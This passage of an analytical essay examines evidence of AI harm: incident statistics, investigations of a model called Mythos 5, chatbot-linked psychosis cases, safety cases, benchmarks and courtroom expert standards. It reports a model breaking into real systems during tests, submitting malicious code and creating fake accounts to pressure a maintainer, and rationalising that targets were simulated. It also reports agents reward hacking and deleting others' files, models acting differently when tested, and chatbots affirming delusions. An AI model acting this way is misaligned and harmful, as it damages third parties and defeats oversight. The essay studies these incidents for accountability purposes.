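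The reruns seem to be the strongest part of the inquiry, since they do not depend on the model describing itself accurately. But an edited transcript may look unnatural, and another AI model had to simulate the responses in the longer reruns. Most reruns also started after the model had already begun to misbehave, and a model that continues an attack from the middle would not necessarily have started one.

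It was harder to explain why Mythos 5 was disposed to act this way. Anthropic found no single root cause in the model's training, but it did find a likely contributor. Some training exercises reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible instead of working around a restriction, and Anthropic had left early versions of these out of the final model's training. It later took a copy of the model from midway through training and continued training it with a broader set of such exercises. This copy averaged about 2.8 on a 1-to-10 scale where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, compared with about 4.1 for the released model.

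That experiment resembles a small controlled trial, with training as the treatment. It supports the claim that such exercises reduce biased reasoning. It is weaker evidence about the exercises Anthropic left out, because the experiment used a new, broader set. Before release, the company compared versions with and without the early exercises, and the difference was within the variation it normally saw between training runs.

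A second inquiry reached similar conclusions about Mythos 5. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had seen the model take unauthorised actions affecting real people in nine of 43 test runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it (AISI, 2026).

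In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the test in simulation and questioned the model. The model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

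Simulated reruns have a flaw here, because a model that says its targets are simulated is correct. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating harmful behaviour in such tests as important evidence. The model's poor reasoning supports this recommendation, since the same bad argument could also lead it to conclude that real targets are simulated.

Anthropic was investigating its own models, and AISI was investigating its own test. Anthropic has therefore agreed to let METR, an independent evaluator, investigate the four incidents described in the September assessment, with access to the transcripts and to employees who may share confidential information.

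## Whether such understanding could replace missing AI incident statistics

An investigation can explain why a model attacked a real system on a particular occasion, but it can't show how often models do this. For most AI systems, nobody outside the developer has the figures to work that out. The AI equivalent of epidemiology would be incident statistics, meaning counts of harm relative to the amount of use, ideally with a comparison to people who did not use the system.

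### Counting harms without counting use

Public databases such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor collect reports of harm involving AI. A newer collection, Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, lists 3,607 complaints about AI agents from sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. An AI classifier rated 121 as severe (irreversible or critical harm) and 1,468 as involving no real damage. The compilers warn that the complaints are unverified.

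A database of complaints about AI agents is reasonable evidence that they sometimes delete files or tamper with tests. But it is little help in estimating how often they do so, because nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed without trouble. If complaints double in a year while use triples, the complaint rate has fallen by a third.

Even a count with a denominator can mislead if the denominator includes occasions when the harm could not have happened. The Claude models' unauthorised actions during testing produce very different rates, depending on which runs are in the count:

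| Search | Incidents | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's runs of one security test | 9 | 43 runs | 21% |
| Anthropic's first search, of security tests with possible internet access | 3 | about 141,000 transcripts | 1 in 47,000 |
| Anthropic's wider search | 4 | about 481 million transcripts | 1 in 120 million |

The last two rows use figures from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The 481 million transcripts included training exercises and many tests unrelated to hacking. An initial scan flagged only 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and four incidents in 9.2 million is 1 in 2.3 million. The rows are not strictly comparable, because AISI counted any action outside the scope of its test, while Anthropic counted break-ins. None of the rows gives a rate for ordinary customers, because all the incidents happened in security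 tests with the usual safeguards switched off.

Anthropic's first search also missed a set of transcripts, including the one with the fourth incident, even though the company had all the logs. A public database will therefore miss many more incidents.

### What developers have to report in December 2026

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents. These include deaths, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to health, property or the environment. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives deadlines of 15 days in general, 10 days after a death, and 2 days for infrastructure failures and widespread infringements.

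In practice, providers probably do not have to report incidents under Article 73 of the EU AI Act yet. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the starting date as August 2, 2026, the general date for the Act. But amendments in July 2026 postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk. According to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), those rules apply from December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. The *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* from Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, give the same two dates for incident reporting itself.

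Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the July amendments also give the office a larger role in supervising systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and that the office will receive some serious incident reports directly.

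California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill, developers have 15 days to report, and catastrophic risks are those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. One user's psychiatric illness would therefore normally fall outside the law. The public can't obtain the reports through records requests, according to CalMatters (2025). Legislators and the governor can see them, possibly with parts removed. The office's first annual report is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, so the office has not yet had to publish any figures under the law.

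These duties would leave a gap even once they are all in force. Under the Commission's draft guidance, an incident counts only if the harm would not, or probably would not, have happened without it. One example is a misread scan that leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. Someone must therefore decide specific causation before an incident can be counted. Epidemiologists avoid this by counting every case of a disease among exposed and unexposed people and comparing the totals. A register of harms that companies have already attributed to AI can't support such a comparison, and it will be least complete for harms that have many other causes.

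### Proving harm and proving safety

When statistics are missing, an injured person might use evidence from inside a model to show that the system caused a harm, and a developer might use it to show that the system is safe. One working pathway is enough to prove that a system can produce a harmful output. But to prove safety, a developer must show that no such pathway exists, or that all such pathways together operate too rarely to matter.

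The committee that graded suspected vaccine injuries likewise accepted strong mechanistic evidence as proof of a cause but never treated the lack of a known mechanism as evidence against one. Applying this rule to AI is an inference from medicine, but in both fields a search that finds no harmful mechanism may have missed one.

Rare harms are hard to rule out by testing alone. Suppose a developer wants no more than 1 seriously harmful conversation in 10 million, and it tests a million conversations and finds none. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 3 per million, which is 30 times the target. To bring the bound down to the target, the developer would need to test 30 million conversations without finding a harmful one, or about 47 million if it found one. At the upper bound, a chatbot that has a billion conversations a day could have 3,000 harmful ones daily,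 compared with 100 at the target rate.

Understanding the model could in principle close this gap. Suppose researchers find that the harmful reply occurs only when a certain internal pattern is active, and that the pattern is active in 1 of every 1,000 ordinary conversations. They can then run a million test conversations in which it is active. If all of these are clean, the upper bound for ordinary use is

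1/1,000 × 3/1,000,000 = 3 in a billion

which is about 33 times better than the target. But the calculation depends on the word "only". The full expression is

P(harm) = P(active) × P(harm if active) + P(inactive) × P(harm if inactive)

and the million targeted tests limit only the first term. If the model can produce the same reply by another route, the second term could still be as high as about 3 per million, because only the original tests limit it. GPT-2 had such a spare route: when researchers removed the components that supplied a name, others took over. A mechanism can therefore make tests much more efficient, but to rely on it the developer has to have excluded the other pathways.

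The difference between proving harm and proving safety is smaller when every pathway to harm passes through one point that the developer controls. The four break-ins could not have happened if the security tests had been cut off from the internet, whatever the models were disposed to do. Engineers can check whether a test is connected to the internet far more easily than they can check what a model is disposed to do.

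Proving harm is also harder than finding one pathway, because the pathway has to operate in ordinary use, not only when a researcher intervenes. When a person is injured, the model's computation is only the first part of the causal chain.

### Chatbots and psychosis

Psychiatrists have begun to describe patients who became delusional, or more delusional, during heavy chatbot use, a pattern often called "AI psychosis". In 2025 Joseph Pierre and colleagues reported the case of a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. The chat logs showed that the chatbot had encouraged her. Her delusions resolved after she went into hospital and took antipsychotic medicine, but her psychosis returned three months later.

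Too much changed at once for the apparent dechallenge and rechallenge to isolate the chatbot's effect. Before the relapse she had stopped the antipsychotic, restarted a prescribed stimulant, and resumed heavy chatbot use. Lack of sleep had also preceded the first episode. Stimulants and lack of sleep can both bring on psychosis, and antipsychotics treat it whatever its cause. The case justifies investigating chatbots, but it is weak evidence that one caused her illness.

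Other published cases have similar difficulties:

- Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his 30s whose chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradicted medical advice. Drugs had already made him manic.
- Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, describes a 13-year-old girl who had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot over three months. Some of its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also arrived at hospital with a week of cold symptoms and total insomnia, and with a slight fever, so her doctors had to look for physical causes.
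- Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old man whose psychosis responded poorly to treatment while he was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. The chatbot may have kept the delusions going, but an illness that makes someone withdraw from other people could also increase the hours spent with a chatbot.

*Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) provisionally proposes that a vulnerable person's heavy use combines with a chatbot's tendency to flatter and invent facts, and that this contributes to delusions. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* includes seven articles on the subject, six of them conceptual. In the seventh, simulated users expressed increasingly delusional thoughts to several chatbots. All the chatbots reinforced the delusions to some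 degree, particularly when the user hinted at them instead of stating them outright. This is laboratory evidence that chatbots agree with delusions, but there is little evidence beyond the case reports that such agreement causes illness in someone who would otherwise have stayed well.

Coincidence is a serious rival explanation because so many people use chatbots. Suppose that 25 in 100,000 adults have a first episode of psychosis each year and that 100 million adults use chatbots regularly. About 25,000 users would have a first episode each year, or 480 a week, even if chatbots were harmless. Many of their chat logs would contain delusions, since people in the early stages of psychosis often look online for explanations of what they are experiencing.

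In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations, which was about 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users at the time. This estimate has a denominator, but it includes no comparison with people who don't use chatbots, and it doesn't separate out users who were ill before they started. A relative risk therefore can't be calculated from it.

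### What a look inside the chatbot would add to a lawsuit

A chat log contains every message with its time, so it is a much better record of exposure than Westberry had. The log is enough to prove that the chatbot endorsed a delusion, so nobody needs to examine activations for that.

The model's internals could help explain why it endorsed the delusion. A probe might suggest that the model had detected signs of illness in the user's messages. To measure the design's effect, an expert could give the same conversation to 1,000 copies of the chatbot and 1,000 copies of a version trained to be less agreeable. If the original endorses the delusion in 60% of runs and the alternative in 10%, the relative risk is 6. By the formula (RR − 1) / RR, the design would account for about 83% of the original's endorsements. That would be strong evidence that a safer design was available, which matters for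 proving a defect or negligence.

None of this would show how the endorsement affected the person who read it, because a court can rerun the chatbot but cannot repeat what happened to the patient. The dispute over medical causation would still depend on case reports, the patient's history, ruling out other causes, and whatever population data exist.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, one of the best-known lawsuits over a chatbot, ended before a court assessed expert evidence on causation. The case concerned a 14-year-old boy in Florida who killed himself after months of heavy chatbot use. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the claims proceed, assuming that the alleged facts were true, as judges do at that stage. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026.

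The medical cases suggest how a judge might treat such an expert, although this is an inference. In the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, *McClain* would probably require the expert to prove general causation and to account for how often psychosis occurs without chatbot use. A psychiatrist with a few case reports would struggle to do this. The same psychiatrist might do better in the Fourth Circuit under *Westberry*, especially if the patient had improved after losing access to the chatbot, with no change in sleep or medication, and worsened after regaining it.

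### The use of internals in a safety case

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long prepared them for hazardous installations such as nuclear plants. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, sets out four arguments that an AI developer might make: that the model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it would behave well despite being capable of harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers consider it safe. Examining the model's internals could contribute most to the third argument.

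Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out an ambitious goal for interpretability in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He compared it to a brain scan that would probably reveal a model's tendency to deceive or seek power, and hoped that by 2027 interpretability could reliably detect most problems in a model. This is attractive because statistics come too late for a harm that must not happen even once, and a new model has no record of use. Behavioural tests can also mislead, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. To check for this, researchers can look for the internal pattern that represents being tested, suppress it, and see whether the model behaves worse.

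How much a clean scan proves depends on how many faults the scan would catch. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden tendency, and that the scan wrongly raises an alarm for 5% of sound models. If it catches 60% of dangerous ones, a clean result lowers the chance of danger to

(0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 4.5%

If a scan catches 95% of faults, the chance that one remains undetected falls to about 0.6%. The best tool in *AuditBench* found the planted behaviour in 58% of runs, and it worked from outside the model. Running several scans would help only if they tended to miss different faults.

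Developers have begun to write such arguments about their own models. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of the company's models contributing substantially to a catastrophe through misaligned actions was "very low, but not fully negligible". A model is misaligned if it has goals or tendencies that its developers did not intend.

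The longer argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has eight main claims. One is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects their behaviour generally. The company supports this with its experience of earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to go wrong, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and a direct assessment of their alignment. Other claims are that the models probably lack strong covert abilities and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. Examining the models' internals could strengthen the direct assessment, but that assessment is only one part of the support for one claim. Anthropic also lists ways the argument could fail, such as the models recognising tests more often, or having stronger covert abilities, than it believes.

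METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed this argument in October. METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

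In Clymer's terms, METR was persuaded mostly by the argument from inability. That argument weakens as models become more capable, so evidence from the models' internals would have to replace it just when a mistake would do the most harm. METR's conclusion is also less independent than it might appear. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, although it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions.

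### What behavioural tests offer instead

Anyone can compare models by giving them the same tasks. On December 1, 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of such tests. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, which means cheating to complete a task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up storage space and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

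On average across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Unlike the incident databases, these figures include a known number of runs and a comparison between models. A plaintiff could use them to argue that a safer design was feasible, because another company had already built one.

Scenario tests are much less useful for proving that a harm is very rare. Faisal reports that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. If each scenario had one variant, there would be 125 runs, and a rate of 0.8% would mean one instance of cheating, with a 95% interval from 0.02% to 4.4%. More variants would narrow the interval, but no feasible number would bring it near 1 in 10 million.

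The scenarios also differ from ordinary work, and cheating depends heavily on the circumstances. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When given a new problem, 70% of agents that had earlier seen a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 32% of those that had seen no teammates' work. The relative risk is about 2.2, so seeing the cheat accounted for 54% of the cheating among the exposed agents, an effect that a test of agents working alone would have missed.

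Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes an argument for taking such tests seriously anyway, which is that a model's cheating when little is at stake suggests trouble when the stakes are higher. This is plausible, but it is an extrapolation, like predicting effects in people from effects in laboratory animals. If interpretability researchers found the same internal pattern behind cheating in the tests and in real work, and could stop both by suppressing it, the rates of cheating in the tests would be a better guide to real use.

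### How Rule 702 might treat internal evidence

Rule 702 applies to any expert who testifies about a model's internals, for either side. We can again only infer from the medical cases how judges will apply it, but the methods differ fairly clearly on the *Daubert* factors.

Reruns should do best on error rates, because an expert can replay a conversation 1,000 times with and without a change and report how often the behaviour occurs in each case, with confidence intervals. The opposing expert can then repeat the experiment. Descriptions of activations should do worse, because nobody knows how often Anthropic's natural language tool would produce a false alarm in a real dispute. *AuditBench* provides success rates, but for behaviours that researchers had planted.

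General acceptance has been only one factor for admitting expert testimony since *Daubert*, and the field is still unsettled. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are "no settled methods" for measuring whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on the published alignment tests. Cotra is discussing loss of control, but a judge would find similar disagreement over sparse autoencoders. Experts agree much more about the simpler method of changing an input and comparing the results.

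*Kumho*'s standard of ordinary professional rigour may be the hardest to meet. Anthropic's investigators gave activations little weight, so a witness who relied mainly on them would be claiming more than the people who build the tools do. The witness would also have to address other explanations for the same behaviour, as the oncologist in *Engilis* had to address obesity.

Access is a harder problem than any of these, because the defendant usually holds the model. A plaintiff who can only send prompts to the current version may be testing a different model from the one that caused the harm. American courts can order a company to hand over relevant evidence, or to let an expert run experiments under confidentiality rules, but they can refuse if the burden is disproportionate to the case. The EU's new liability directive also provides for disclosure. An expert who obtained the weights would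 still need expensive hardware, and perhaps the company's own interpretability tools, to interpret them.

The evidence can also disappear. Article 73 requires a provider to tell the authorities before altering a system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The European Commission's draft lists software updates, overwritten training data and changed logs as possible examples. In the United States, a company must preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit, but it may have retired the model long before then.

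A company that offers its own analysis as proof of safety raises the opposite concern, because it could run a hundred analyses and present only the most reassuring. It would still have to persuade the judge that the testimony is reliable, which would be hard if nobody else could repeat the work. Berger's argument about untested products also applies by analogy, since a company has a reason not to study its model's internals if the findings can be used only against it. A judge can weaken that incentive by refusing to hear a company's assurances about a model unless the other side's expert has had the chance to examine the model.
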